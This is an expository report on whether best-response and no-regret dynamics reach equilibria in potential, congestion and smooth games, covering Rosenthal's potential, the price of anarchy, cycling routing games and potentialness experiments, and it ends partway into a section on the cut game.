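# Convergence of best-response and no-regret dynamics in potential games and smooth games

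## What are best-response dynamics, potential games and smooth games?

Best-response dynamics are a simple model of how the players of a game might reach an equilibrium. Players take turns switching to the strategy that is best for them given what the others are currently doing, until nobody wants to switch. Whether play ever stops depends on the game. It always stops in finite *potential games*, where a single function of the outcome, the potential, changes by exactly as much as the moving player's own cost, so every selfish improvement also lowers the potential. The theory of *smooth games* uses an inequality on the players' costs to limit how bad selfish play can be for the group, and the limit often holds even when play has not settled.

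Traffic is the usual example in both theories. Each driver picks a route, the delay on a road depends on how many drivers take it, and no one coordinates their choices. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) describes potential games and their best-known members, congestion games, as the canonical baseline of algorithmic game theory. This branch of theoretical computer science uses algorithms and complexity theory to study strategic behaviour.

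### Games, best responses and equilibria

A game here has a finite number $k$ of players. Player $i$ picks a strategy $s_i$ from a finite set $S_i$, and an *outcome* $s=(s_1,\dots,s_k)$ lists everyone's choices. Each player has a cost $C_i(s)$ that depends on the whole outcome. In the outcome $(s_i',s_{-i})$, player $i$ plays $s_i'$ and everyone else plays as in $s$. Some games are more naturally described with payoffs, which players want to raise. The equilibrium definitions carry over to these games with the inequalities reversed.

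A *best response* for player $i$ is a strategy $s_i'$ that minimizes $C_i(s_i',s_{-i})$ while the other players' strategies stay fixed. In best-response dynamics, the player who moves switches to a best response. In *better-response dynamics*, the player may make any switch that lowers their cost. Usage varies, and Roughgarden (2013), in *Algorithmic Game Theory*, uses "best-response dynamics" for any sequence of improving moves and mentions the narrower usage in a footnote. Neither rule specifies who moves next. The order may be arbitrary or random, or the player with the most to gain may move first, and some results on convergence speed depend on the order.

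An outcome $s$ is a *pure Nash equilibrium* if no player can lower its cost by changing alone:

$$C_i(s)\le C_i(s_i',s_{-i})\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every } s_i'\in S_i .$$

Best-response dynamics can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has none, so there the process runs for ever.

Two relaxations of Nash equilibrium allow small remaining incentives to deviate. In an *α-approximate equilibrium*, no player can cut its cost by more than a factor of α, and in an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no player can cut it by more than the amount ε. Suppose only one player can improve, by lowering its cost from 100 to 95. The outcome is then a 5-Nash equilibrium and a 1.053-approximate equilibrium. If that player could instead lower its cost from 10 to 5, the outcome would still be a 5-Nash equilibrium, but α would have to be at least 2.

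### Randomised play and regret

Players may also randomise. In a *mixed Nash equilibrium*, each player independently draws its strategy from a probability distribution, and no player can lower its expected cost by changing its distribution alone. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) illustrates the difference between pure and mixed equilibria with four players who each choose one of six identical resources. Each player's cost is the number of players on its resource. When the players choose four different resources, each has cost 1, and this is a pure equilibrium. When each player instead picks uniformly at random, each of the other three is on its resource with probability 1/6, so its expected cost is 1 + 3 × 1/6 = 3/2 whichever resource it picks. This is a mixed equilibrium, and every player's expected cost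 is higher than in the pure one.

If the players' random choices may depend on one another, for instance because a common signal steers them, the set of possible equilibria grows. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over outcomes such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C_i(s)]\le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C_i(s_i',s_{-i})]\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } s_i'\in S_i .$$

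The player on the right-hand side commits to one fixed strategy before it learns anything about the draw. Suppose, in the game with six resources, that a coin toss selects either the even resources or the odd ones, and the four players are then assigned at random to the three selected resources, two on one and one on each of the others. Each player's expected cost is 3/2. If a player instead always used one resource, say resource 4, the expected number of other players there would be 1/2, so its expected cost would still be 3/2. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. However, a player who sees that it is assigned to resource 2 can infer that resource 3 is empty, and moving there would give it a cost of 1. *Correlated equilibrium* is a stricter notion that excludes such gains by requiring that no player can lower its expected cost by switching, even after seeing its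 own assignment.

Coarse correlated equilibria matter because of what learning players produce. Suppose the players play the same game for $T$ rounds, with outcomes $s^1,\dots,s^T$. Player $i$'s average *regret* is

$$\frac1T\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_i(s^t)-\min_{s_i'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_i(s_i',s^t_{-i})\right],$$

that is, how much better it would have done, per round, with the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. Play is *no-regret* if this quantity tends to zero (or falls below it) for every player as $T$ grows. The comparison with one fixed strategy may look modest, but a stronger benchmark is out of reach. Roughgarden's lectures give the example of an adversary who, each day, puts a cost of 1 on whichever of two actions the learner is likelier to take and 0 on the other. The learner expects to pay at least $T/2$, while the best sequence of actions in hindsight would have cost nothing.

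The regret condition and the equilibrium condition are the same inequality, except that the first averages over rounds and the second over a distribution. So the long-run distribution of outcomes under no-regret play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, though it may not approach any single point in that set. Players who cycled endlessly through the even and odd outcomes above would have no regret but would never settle on a single outcome.

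### Congestion games and Rosenthal's potential

In a *congestion game* there is a set of resources, each player's strategies are sets of resources, and each resource $e$ has a cost function $c_e$. Write $x_e$ for the load of $e$, the number of players who use it. Everyone on the resource pays $c_e(x_e)$, and a player's cost is the sum over the resources in its strategy. In a road network the resources are the road segments and the strategies are routes. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and found the function that makes them tractable:

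$$\Phi(s)=\sum_{e}\sum_{j=1}^{x_e}c_e(j).$$

One way to read the inner sum is to imagine the users of a resource arriving one after another, each paying the cost at the load it finds on arrival, itself included. The order of arrival makes no difference to the sum, so any user may count as the last to have come. Now let player $i$ switch from $s_i$ to $s_i'$. Every resource it joins adds a term $c_e(x_e+1)$ to the potential, every resource it abandons sheds the last term $c_e(x_e)$, and nothing else changes:

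$$\Phi(s_i',s_{-i})-\Phi(s)=\sum_{e\in s_i'\setminus s_i}c_e(x_e+1)-\sum_{e\in s_i\setminus s_i'}c_e(x_e)=C_i(s_i',s_{-i})-C_i(s).$$

The second equality holds because those terms are exactly the costs that the mover adds and drops. Resources in both strategies keep the same load, so their costs cancel. The argument never assumes that costs rise with load, so it also covers games in which sharing a resource lowers each user's cost, such as those where users split the fixed price of a link.

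A game with any function $\Phi$ of this kind is a *potential game*. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named the class in 1996 and proved the converse of Rosenthal's result, that every potential game is equivalent to some congestion game. No player can lower its own cost by moving from an outcome that minimizes $\Phi$, since the move would lower $\Phi$ too. Every finite potential game therefore has a pure Nash equilibrium.

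The potential differs from the players' total cost, $C(s)=\sum_i C_i(s)=\sum_e x_e c_e(x_e)$. For example, a resource with three users and a per-user cost equal to its load adds $1+2+3=6$ to the potential but $3\times 3=9$ to the total cost. The difference is the extra cost that later arrivals impose on the users already there, which selfish players ignore.

### A three-player example

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, constructed a game in which this gap makes an equilibrium as inefficient as possible for linear costs. The smallest version has three players and six resources, $g_1,g_2,g_3$ and $h_1,h_2,h_3$, each with cost equal to its load. Player $i$ has two strategies, a *short* one, $\{g_i,h_i\}$, and a *long* one, $\{g_{i+1},h_{i-1},h_{i+1}\}$, where the indices wrap around so that 1 follows 3.

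If everyone plays short, no resource has more than one user. Each player has a cost of 2, the total cost is 6 and the potential is 6. A player who switched to long would share each of its three new resources with another player and have a cost of 6, so nobody switches.

If everyone plays long, each $g$ has one user and each $h$ has two. Each player's cost is $1+2+2=5$, for a total of 15. The potential is $3\times1+3\times(1+2)=12$. If player 1 switched to short, it would share $g_1$ with player 3 and $h_1$ with both other players, so its cost would be $2+3=5$, the same as before. By symmetry, no player gains by switching, so this is also a pure Nash equilibrium, although each player is indifferent between the two strategies.

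If player 1 makes that indifferent switch anyway, the others can then gain by switching too. Player 2 pays 5 and would pay 3 on short. Once player 2 has moved, player 3 pays 6 and would pay 2 on short.

| Strategies of players 1, 2, 3 | Their costs | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| long, long, long | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 12 |
| short, long, long | 5, 5, 6 | 16 | 12 |
| short, short, long | 4, 3, 6 | 13 | 10 |
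| short, short, short | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 6 |

From the second row onwards, these are best-response dynamics. Player 2 lowers their own cost by 2, and the potential falls from 12 to 10. Player 3 then lowers their own cost by 4, and the potential falls from 10 to 6. The total cost falls by more, first by 3 and then by 7, because each move also lowers costs for the players left behind. In the step from the first row to the second, however, the total cost rises from 15 to 16, although the player who moves is no worse off and the potential does not change. The potential can therefore show progress toward an equilibrium without showing that the players are better off as a group.

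### The price of anarchy and smoothness

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed measuring the inefficiency of equilibria by dividing the cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible total cost, a ratio now known as the *price of anarchy*. In the example, the lowest total is 6, since every strategy contains at least two resources and each costs at least 1. The worst pure equilibrium costs 15, because in any outcome that mixes short and long, some player wants to move. The price of anarchy for pure equilibria is therefore $15/6=5/2$. For a larger set of equilibria, such as the coarse correlated equilibria, the ratio is at least as high, because the set may include worse equilibria.

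Many proofs of upper bounds on this ratio turn out to have the same skeleton, and Roughgarden isolated it. A game is *(λ, μ)-smooth* if the inequality

$$\sum_{i}C_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\le\mu\,C(s)+\lambda\,C(s^*)$$

holds whichever outcomes we choose as $s$ and $s^*$.

The left-hand side sums costs over $k$ separate switches, not one joint switch from $s$ to $s^*$. In each, one player switches to its part of $s^*$ while everyone else stays at $s$, and the sum includes only that player's cost. When λ and μ are small, the others' choices can do only limited harm to a player who tries its part of a good outcome.

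Let $s$ be a pure Nash equilibrium, $s^*$ an outcome with the lowest total cost, and suppose that $\lambda>0$ and $\mu<1$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
C(s)&=\sum_i C_i(s)\\
&\le\sum_i C_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\\
&\le\mu\,C(s)+\lambda\,C(s^*).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of total cost. The second uses the equilibrium condition once for each player, with $s_i^*$ as the strategy it declines to switch to. The third is smoothness. Subtracting $\mu\,C(s)$ from both sides and dividing by $1-\mu$ gives

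$$C(s)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(s^*).$$

The proof uses the fact that $s$ is an equilibrium only in the second line, and only for the deviations $s_i^*$. The smoothness inequality holds for all outcomes, including those that are not equilibria. This is why bounds of this type extend to conditions weaker than exact equilibrium.

Congestion games with affine costs, meaning $c_e(x)=a_ex+b_e$ with nonnegative coefficients, are all (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. This follows from an inequality between whole numbers that Christodoulou and Koutsoupias noticed. The resulting bound is $(5/3)/(2/3)=5/2$. In the three-player game, take $s$ to be all long and $s^*$ all short. A player who switches alone from long to short has cost 5, so the left-hand side of the smoothness inequality is 15. The right-hand side is $\tfrac53\times6+\tfrac13\times15=10+5=15$. The two sides are equal, and no better bound is possible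 for this class of games. The inequality is strict if we exchange the two outcomes, which gives $18\le27$. It is also strict if $s$ is the second row of the table, which is not an equilibrium and gives $5+3+4=12\le15\tfrac13$.

For payoffs $\Pi_i$ and total welfare $W$, the condition becomes $\sum_i\Pi_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\ge\lambda W(s^*)-\mu W(s)$, and the same three-line proof shows that an equilibrium achieves at least a fraction $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the best possible welfare. Some papers, such as *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), invert the fraction and state the bound as $(1+\mu)/\lambda$, so a larger number is worse, as with costs.

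A game can have a potential without being usefully smooth, and vice versa. Congestion games in which players differ in size can be smooth but have no pure equilibrium, so those games cannot have a potential. Conversely, Roughgarden describes a game with Rosenthal's potential in which $k$ players travel between the same two points, each choosing one of two links and splitting its fixed cost equally with its other users. One link costs $k$ and the other slightly more than 1. Everyone using the expensive link is an equilibrium, because each player pays 1 and would pay slightly more by switching alone. This equilibrium costs nearly $k$ times the minimum, so no choice of λ and μ can yield a bound much below $k$. Some games are not smooth for any finite λ and μ. In many models of network formation, a disconnected network has infinite cost for its members, and the network may well be disconnected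 when one player follows $s^*$ and the rest follow $s$, even if $s$ and $s^*$ are both good outcomes.

### Other meanings of "smooth"

From here on, "smooth game" means a game that satisfies the (λ, μ) inequality, but the literature uses the term in at least three other ways. In *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025), a smooth game has continuous strategy sets and differentiable utilities whose gradients are Lipschitz, meaning they change at a bounded rate. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) uses the term the same way and notes that any finite game is smooth once its players may randomise, because expected utilities are polynomials in the probabilities. Smoothness in this sense is a technical convenience and does not usefully bound the price of anarchy.

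*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) applies "smooth" to the potential instead, again meaning that its gradient is Lipschitz. This report will call that "a potential with Lipschitz gradient". *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) uses the term differently. In its *smoothed* best-response dynamics, a regularising term keeps each player's choice from jumping abruptly from one strategy to another. *D3C* (2020), on reducing the price of anarchy among learning agents, uses two senses in a single derivation, starting from the (λ, μ) definition and assuming Lipschitz gradients a few lines later. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) avoids the confusion by using the phrase "Roughgarden's notion".

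### Whether play stops, how soon, and how good the result is

Whether play stops at an equilibrium and how soon it stops are separate questions. In a finite potential game, play must stop because each improving move lowers the potential, so no outcome can repeat. How soon it stops is much harder to say. The example took only two moves, but $k$ players with two strategies each have $2^k$ outcomes, and the potential may fall in many tiny steps.

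Neither of these determines how good the outcome is. In the three-player game, if all players start on long, they are already at an equilibrium with a total cost of 15. If they start one indifferent move away, play ends at a total cost of 6. The smoothness bound holds for both outcomes because it guarantees only that no equilibrium costs more than 15, but it doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

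## When are best-response dynamics certain to reach an equilibrium?

In a finite game, best-response dynamics must reach an equilibrium if improving moves can never lead back to an earlier outcome. Potential games have this property because every improving move lowers the potential. Call a sequence of outcomes $s^0,s^1,\dots$ an *improvement path* if each outcome differs from the previous one in a single player's strategy and the change strictly lowers that player's cost. In a potential game with $N$ outcomes, an improvement path never repeats an outcome, so it has at most $N-1$ moves. When no player can extend the path, play is at a pure Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley called the finiteness of all improvement paths the *finite improvement property*. It guarantees convergence for any order of moves and any choice among the improving strategies, as long as somebody moves whenever somebody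 can improve.

### Weaker conditions than an exact potential

The proof uses only the sign of the change in $\Phi$, so it also works for an *ordinal potential*, a function that falls exactly when the mover's cost falls. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, gives an example with payoffs instead of costs, so the function rises exactly when the mover's payoff rises. Firms choose quantities $q_1,\dots,q_n>0$, each unit costs $c$ to make, and all units sell at a price $p(Q)$ that depends on total output $Q$. Firm $i$ earns $q_i(p(Q)-c)$. The function $q_1q_2\cdots q_n\,(p(Q)-c)$ equals firm $i$'s profit times the product of the other firms' quantities, which is positive and which firm $i$ does not control. The function therefore rises exactly when the moving firm's profit rises, though usually by a different amount. If the firms choose from a finite list of quantities, improving moves must eventually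 end.

A *generalised ordinal potential* must fall whenever the mover's cost falls, but may rise, fall or stay the same when the mover is indifferent. Suppose player 1 chooses top or bottom and player 2 chooses left or right, with costs (1, 1) at top left, (0, 1) at bottom left, (2, 0) at bottom right and (0, 1) at top right. Improving moves lead from top left through bottom left and bottom right to top right, where they stop. An ordinal potential would have to fall on each of these three moves, but it would also need equal values at top left and top right because player 2 is indifferent between them, so none exists. A generalised ordinal potential does exist, because its values at top left and top right can differ.

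Every finite game with the finite improvement property has a generalised ordinal potential. One such potential, $\Phi(s)$, is the length of the longest improvement path that starts at $s$, which falls by at least one with every improving move. A weaker kind of potential therefore could not guarantee convergence for every order of improving moves.

Weaker conditions guarantee convergence if the dynamics restrict the order or choice of moves. In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 pays 1 if the coins differ and player 2 pays 1 if they match, so one player always wants to switch. If each player also has a third option that always costs less than heads or tails, best-response dynamics stop after at most two moves, but better-response dynamics could still alternate between heads and tails forever.

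A game is *weakly acyclic* if from every outcome at least one improvement path leads to a pure equilibrium, even if other paths cycle. In such a game, whether play converges can depend on the order in which the players move. For example, suppose we add a third player, who controls a switch, to matching pennies. With the switch off, players 1 and 2 play as before. With it on, each of them pays 0 for heads and 1 for tails. Player 3 pays 1 with the switch on; with it off, player 3 pays 2 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. Suppose the switch starts off and the players move repeatedly in the order 1, 2, 3. Player 2 always makes the coins differ just before player 3 moves, so player 3 leaves the switch off and play never settles. In the order 2, 1, 3, the coins match when player 3 moves, so player 3 turns the switch on. Players 1 and 2 then both choose heads in the next round, which gives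 an equilibrium.

If moves are chosen at random, play reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 in any finite weakly acyclic game. From every outcome, play reaches an equilibrium within some fixed number $L$ of steps with probability at least some fixed $p>0$. The chance that it has not done so after $nL$ steps is therefore at most $(1-p)^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows.

| What holds in the finite game | Moves that reach a pure equilibrium |
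|---|---|
| It has an exact, ordinal or generalised ordinal potential | Any improving moves in any order |
| Best responses cannot form a cycle | Best responses in any order |
| Some sequence of best responses leads from each outcome to an equilibrium | Best responses by randomly chosen players, with probability 1 |
| Some improvement path leads from each outcome to an equilibrium | Random improving moves by randomly chosen players, with probability 1 |

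### A routing game that never settles

Congestion games can lose all of these properties when players differ in size. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005), in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, constructed a two-player routing game with no pure equilibrium, which Roughgarden (2007) presents as follows in *Routing Games*. Player 1 has one unit of traffic and player 2 has two, and each player sends all of their traffic from $s$ to $t$ along a single route. With $x$ units on a road, the cost per unit is $47x$ on $s\to t$, $3x^2$ on $s\to v$, $x^2+44$ on $v\to t$, $x+33$ on $s\to w$, $13x$ on $w\to t$ and $6x^2$ on $v\to w$. The four routes are direct ($s\to t$), upper ($s\to v\to t$), lower ($s\to w\to t$) and zigzag ($s\to v\to w\to t$).

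| Player 1's route | Player 2's route | Best-response move | Mover's cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | upper | player 1 to zigzag | 47 → 46 |
| zigzag | upper | player 2 to lower | 75 → 74 |
| zigzag | lower | player 1 to direct | 48 → 47 |
| direct | lower | player 2 to upper | 61 → 60 |

In the first row, for example, if player 1 took the zigzag, it would share $s\to v$ with player 2, at $3\times 3^2=27$ per unit, and have the other two roads to itself, at 6 and 13, for a total of 46. Each move saves the mover exactly 1 per unit, and after the fourth move the players are back where they started. The game therefore has no potential of any kind, because a potential would have to fall with each of the four moves and still end at its initial value.

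In each of the four rows, only one player wants to move, so no row is an equilibrium and changing the order of moves does not help. The game has no equilibrium outside these rows either, because player 1's best response is always the zigzag or the direct route, and player 2's best response to those is the lower or the upper route.

### Which costs guarantee an equilibrium when players differ in size?

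In a *weighted congestion game*, each player has a weight, and a resource's cost per unit depends on the total weight of its users. For each resource, Rosenthal's potential adds up the costs its users would incur if they arrived one by one, and his proof requires this total to be the same for every order of arrival. Suppose players of weights 1 and 2 share a resource, and each player's cost is its weight times the cost per unit. If the cost per unit equals the load, the total is $1\times1+2\times3=7$ when the lighter player arrives first and $2\times2+1\times3=7$ when the heavier one does. If the cost per unit is the square of the load, the total is $1\times1+2\times9=19$ when the lighter player arrives first and $2\times4+1\times9=17$ when the heavier one does, so the proof does not apply.

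Affine costs behave like the linear one here, so affine weighted congestion games have an exact potential. Exponential costs $ae^{\kappa x}+b$ also give a potential if all resources have the same $\kappa>0$. In the sum, the term for each arrival of weight $w$ then has the factor $1-e^{-\kappa w}$ instead of $w$, and the exponential terms telescope to a value that depends only on the total load. The resulting potential is ordinal, meaning that it changes in the same direction as the moving player's cost but by a different amount.

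*On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Harks and Klimm, 2012) proves that, with three or more players, a set of continuous cost functions guarantees a pure equilibrium in every weighted congestion game only if all the functions are affine, or all are exponential with a common exponent. The same condition is necessary and sufficient for every such game to have the finite improvement property. With two players, the functions must all be monotonic, and any two nonconstant ones must be affine transformations of each other. The routing game violates this condition because it uses both $47x$ and $3x^2$.

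Many of the cost functions that engineers use are not on the list. Harks and Klimm mention the fourth-degree road delays of the U.S. Bureau of Public Roads and the standard queueing delay $1/(u-x)$ for a link of capacity $u$. For each type, there is a three-player game that has no pure equilibrium even though all its resources have the same cost function.

These results allow players to have any sets of strategies, but restricting those sets can guarantee an equilibrium. Monotonic costs are enough if each strategy is a single resource and all players have the same options. Improving moves can still cycle in those games, so some orders of moves may never reach an equilibrium. For weighted congestion games in general, *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2018) notes that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given game has a pure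 equilibrium.

### Cycles in network formation

Cycles also occur in games that have equilibria. *The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability* (Bui-Xuan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies players who build a network out of links that are active only at certain moments. A player pays α for each moment at which it keeps a link active, plus the number of hops to every other player. Routes must use links in increasing order of time. The complete network with every link active at moment 1 is always an equilibrium, since all distances are 1 and nobody can drop a link without losing contact with the player at its other end.

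For α ≥ 3, however, best responses can cycle. In a network of nine players, three of them, $v_1$, $v_3$ and $v_5$, take turns to reconsider a direct link to a common target $u$. At the start, $v_1$ and $v_5$ have this link. Player $v_1$ drops its own because it can still reach $u$ in three hops through $v_5$. Then $v_3$ buys a link and $v_5$ drops its own. In the second round $v_1$ buys, $v_3$ drops and $v_5$ buys, so after six moves the network returns to its original state. Bui-Xuan and colleagues only sketch the proof. The cycle rules out an exact, ordinal or generalised ordinal potential, but they leave open whether the game is weakly acyclic, meaning that from every network some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium.

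### Where play ends up if it never stops

Goemans and colleagues described long-run play in a way that covers all of these cases. They used a graph with one node for each outcome and an arrow for each best-response move. A *sink equilibrium* is a set of outcomes that no arrow leaves and in which every outcome can be reached from every other by following arrows. A pure equilibrium in which each player's strategy is their only best response is a sink equilibrium with a single node.

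Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium. If we group outcomes that can reach one another through best-response moves, the moves between groups cannot form a cycle, so at least one group has no move leading out. Such a group is a sink equilibrium. If a randomly chosen player moves at each step, play enters a sink equilibrium with probability 1 and then stays there.

In the routing game, the only sink is the set of four outcomes in the table. Goemans and colleagues define the cost of a sink as the average total cost of its outcomes, weighted by how often random play visits each in the long run. The four total costs are 167, 196, 196 and 169. Since exactly one player wants to move in each outcome, play spends a quarter of its time in each, and the average is 182. The lowest total cost of any outcome is 167, so this game's *price of sinking* is $182/167\approx1.09$. This ratio is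 used in place of the price of anarchy when no pure equilibrium exists. In other games, sinks can be far worse for the group than any Nash equilibrium.

### Games close to a potential game

A sink may be small or may contain most of the game, and its definition doesn't limit how much players in it could still gain by moving. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) obtains such a limit by comparing the game with a nearby potential game. The distance between the two games, called the *maximum pairwise difference* $\delta$, is the largest difference between a player's gain from changing strategy in one game and the gain from the same change in the other. Finding the closest potential game is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve reliably.

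One of their examples has these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 8, 2 | 8, 8 |
| **Player 1: B** | 2, 2 | 12, 10 |

In the cycle from (A, A) to (A, B), (B, B), (B, A) and back to (A, A), the players who move gain 6, 4, −8 and 6, a total of 8. In a potential game the sum would be zero, because the potential returns to its starting value. The smallest correction that makes the sum zero subtracts 2 from each of the four gains, so $\delta=2$.

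Candogan and colleagues prove that better-response and best-response dynamics end up among the $\delta h$-Nash equilibria, where $h$ is the number of outcomes. For random moves, we can see why by looking at sink equilibria. Any improving move inside a sink lies on a cycle of at most $h$ improving moves. A move that gains its player $g$ raises the nearby game's potential by at least $g-\delta$. The potential returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so the gains on the cycle sum to at most $\delta h$, and no single gain can exceed $\delta h$.

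The factor $h$ makes this guarantee weak unless the distance is very small. With ten players and two strategies each, $h$ is 1,024. In the example, $\delta h=8$, which equals the largest gain available anywhere, so the bound excludes no outcome. Play is still certain to reach the exact equilibrium (B, B), because the smallest improving gain is 4, which is more than $\delta$. Every improving move therefore raises the nearby potential, so that potential is a generalised ordinal potential for the original game.

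A game can be close to one that converges and still not converge itself. Candogan and colleagues compare two games in which player 1 always gets 0 for A, and gets 1 for B if player 2 plays A. If both play B, player 1 gets a tiny amount $\theta$ in one game and $-\theta$ in the other. In both games, player 2 gets 1 at (A, A), 0 at (A, B) and (B, A), and 2 at (B, B). Play always ends at (B, B) in the game with $+\theta$, but cycles through all four outcomes in the game with $-\theta$, including one where player 2 can gain 2 by switching. Although the game with $+\theta$ converges, it is not close to a potential game. The switching players' payoff changes around the four outcomes add up to $4-\theta$, so its distance from the nearest potential game is about 1.

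### Approximate potentials for weighted congestion games

Weighted congestion games suggest a relative measure of closeness instead, because the players' costs can differ enormously in scale. In the routing game, when player 1 is on the zigzag and player 2 on the upper route, player 1 cannot improve and player 2 can only go from 75 to 74. The outcome is an α-approximate equilibrium with $\alpha=75/74\approx1.014$. (Hansknecht, Klimm and Skopalik (2014), in *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, give the factor for this game as 61/60, which is the saving in the last row of the table and slightly larger.)

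An *α-approximate potential* is a function that falls whenever a player cuts its cost by more than a factor of α, though it may rise when a player makes a smaller improvement. If players make only these larger improvements, the proof of the finite improvement property still applies, so play stops at an α-approximate equilibrium.

Hansknecht and colleagues build such functions from the arrival sums. For quadratic costs, heavier players arrive first, which gives the lowest total. Moving one player to the end of the order raises the total by at most a quarter of that player's cost on the resource. The worst case is a heavy player who moves behind many tiny players with the same combined weight. So when a player leaves a resource, its total falls by at least three quarters of the player's cost there, and when a player joins one, its total rises by at most the player's new cost there. Any move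 that cuts the player's overall cost by more than a factor of 4/3 therefore lowers the sum of the totals over all resources. The corresponding factor is 3/2 for concave costs and at most $d+1$ for polynomials of degree $d$. For two players and quadratic costs, the best possible guarantee is about 1.054.

Caragiannis and colleagues replace the original game with a *Ψ-game*, which uses a similar expression in the players' weights instead of the $k$-th power of the load. They choose the expression's coefficients so that an exact potential exists. For weights 1 and 2, the squared load is $1+4+2\times2=9$, and its replacement is $2\times(1+4+2)=14$. Costs in the two games differ by at most a factor of $d!$, so an exact equilibrium of the Ψ-game is a $d!$-approximate equilibrium of the original.

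The approximation factor must grow somewhat with the degree $d$. A $d$-approximate equilibrium always exists, but *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2022) proves that some games have none for factors only slightly smaller than $d$, up to logarithmic terms in $d$. Deciding whether a given game has an approximate equilibrium with a factor of roughly this size is NP-complete.

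### Potentialness as a predictor

Worst-case bounds leave open how a typical game behaves when it is neither a potential game nor very close to one. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, tested whether distance from a potential game predicts convergence. They list the mover's gain for every possible change of strategy by one player and split the list into two perpendicular parts. One part, $D_P$, consists of gains that a potential could produce. The other, $D_H$, is a *harmonic* remainder that pushes play round in cycles. *Potentialness* is the relative length of the first part:

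$$P=\frac{\lVert D_P\rVert}{\lVert D_P\rVert+\lVert D_H\rVert}.$$

$P$ is 1 for potential games and 0 for purely harmonic ones. In the example with gains 6, 4, −8 and 6, the potential part is 4, 2, −10 and 4, and the harmonic part is 2, 2, 2 and 2. Their lengths are $\sqrt{136}\approx11.7$ and 4, so $P\approx0.74$. In larger games, the split is computed by multiplying by a matrix that depends only on the numbers of players and strategies, but whose size grows exponentially with the number of players. Bichler and colleagues took two to three minutes to prepare the matrix for four players with seven strategies each, and could then split each further game of that size quickly.

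The experiments used *online mirror descent*, a no-regret rule, rather than best-response dynamics. All players move at once, and each uses exponential factors to raise the probability of strategies that currently give high payoffs and lower that of the others. Earlier work had shown that rules of this type can settle only at *strict* equilibria, where any player who deviates is worse off. A run counted as converged if, within 2,000 rounds, no player could gain more than a fraction $10^{-8}$ by deviating.

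Among standard games, the rule converged in the Prisoner's Dilemma (potentialness 1) and the Battle of the Sexes (0.94), a coordination game in which the players prefer different equilibria. It did not converge in matching pennies (0) or Shapley's three-strategy game (0.36), neither of which has a pure equilibrium.

Bichler and colleagues then generated a million games of each size, with payoffs drawn uniformly at random. Larger games had lower potentialness on average and varied less. Among games of the same size, those with higher potentialness were more likely to have a strict equilibrium, and when they had one, the rule reached it more often. Games with potentialness below 0.4 rarely converged, while those above 0.6 mostly did. Random starting points gave the same pattern, but convergence rates varied widely between games of similar potentialness.

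Potentialness is therefore informative about averages but can mislead about a single game. As $\theta$ shrinks, the potentialness of both games with $\pm\theta$ approaches $\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$, yet best responses always settle in one and never in the other. This is because potentialness depends on the size of the gains, while the finite improvement property depends only on their signs.

Bichler and colleagues also tested auctions and contests with two bidders. They recombined each game's potential and harmonic parts in varying proportions and ran the rule from 100 random starts. The rule converged above a threshold of potentialness that differed between games, and in each game a strict equilibrium appeared at that same threshold. Much of the measure's success at predicting convergence in these games therefore comes from detecting whether there is an equilibrium to reach. The all-pay auction,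 in which losers also pay their bids, had the lowest potentialness and the highest threshold. With known valuations it has no pure equilibrium, and learning failed. When each bidder's valuation was private and could take two or four values, potentialness rose, a pure equilibrium appeared, and the rule converged to it.

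## How many moves can it take to reach an exact equilibrium?

Best-response dynamics can take exponentially many moves to reach a pure equilibrium, even in routing games with linear costs. But when each player's strategies form a structure called a matroid, the number of moves is at most polynomial in the number of players and resources. This case includes load balancing and games where each player chooses any $k$ resources from a list.

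The number of outcomes gives only a very weak bound on the number of moves. To describe the costs of a congestion game, we need just $nm$ numbers, one for each resource and load. But each player may have up to $2^m$ strategies, so there may be as many as $2^{nm}$ outcomes.

### The cut game

In the *cut game*, the players are the nodes of a graph with weighted edges. Each player picks the left or the right side, and its cost is the total weight of its edges to players on the same side. This is a congestion game with two resources per edge, one for each side. A resource costs a player nothing if that player uses it alone, and costs each player the edge's weight if both use it. Rosenthal's potential is therefore the total weight of the edges within the two sides.

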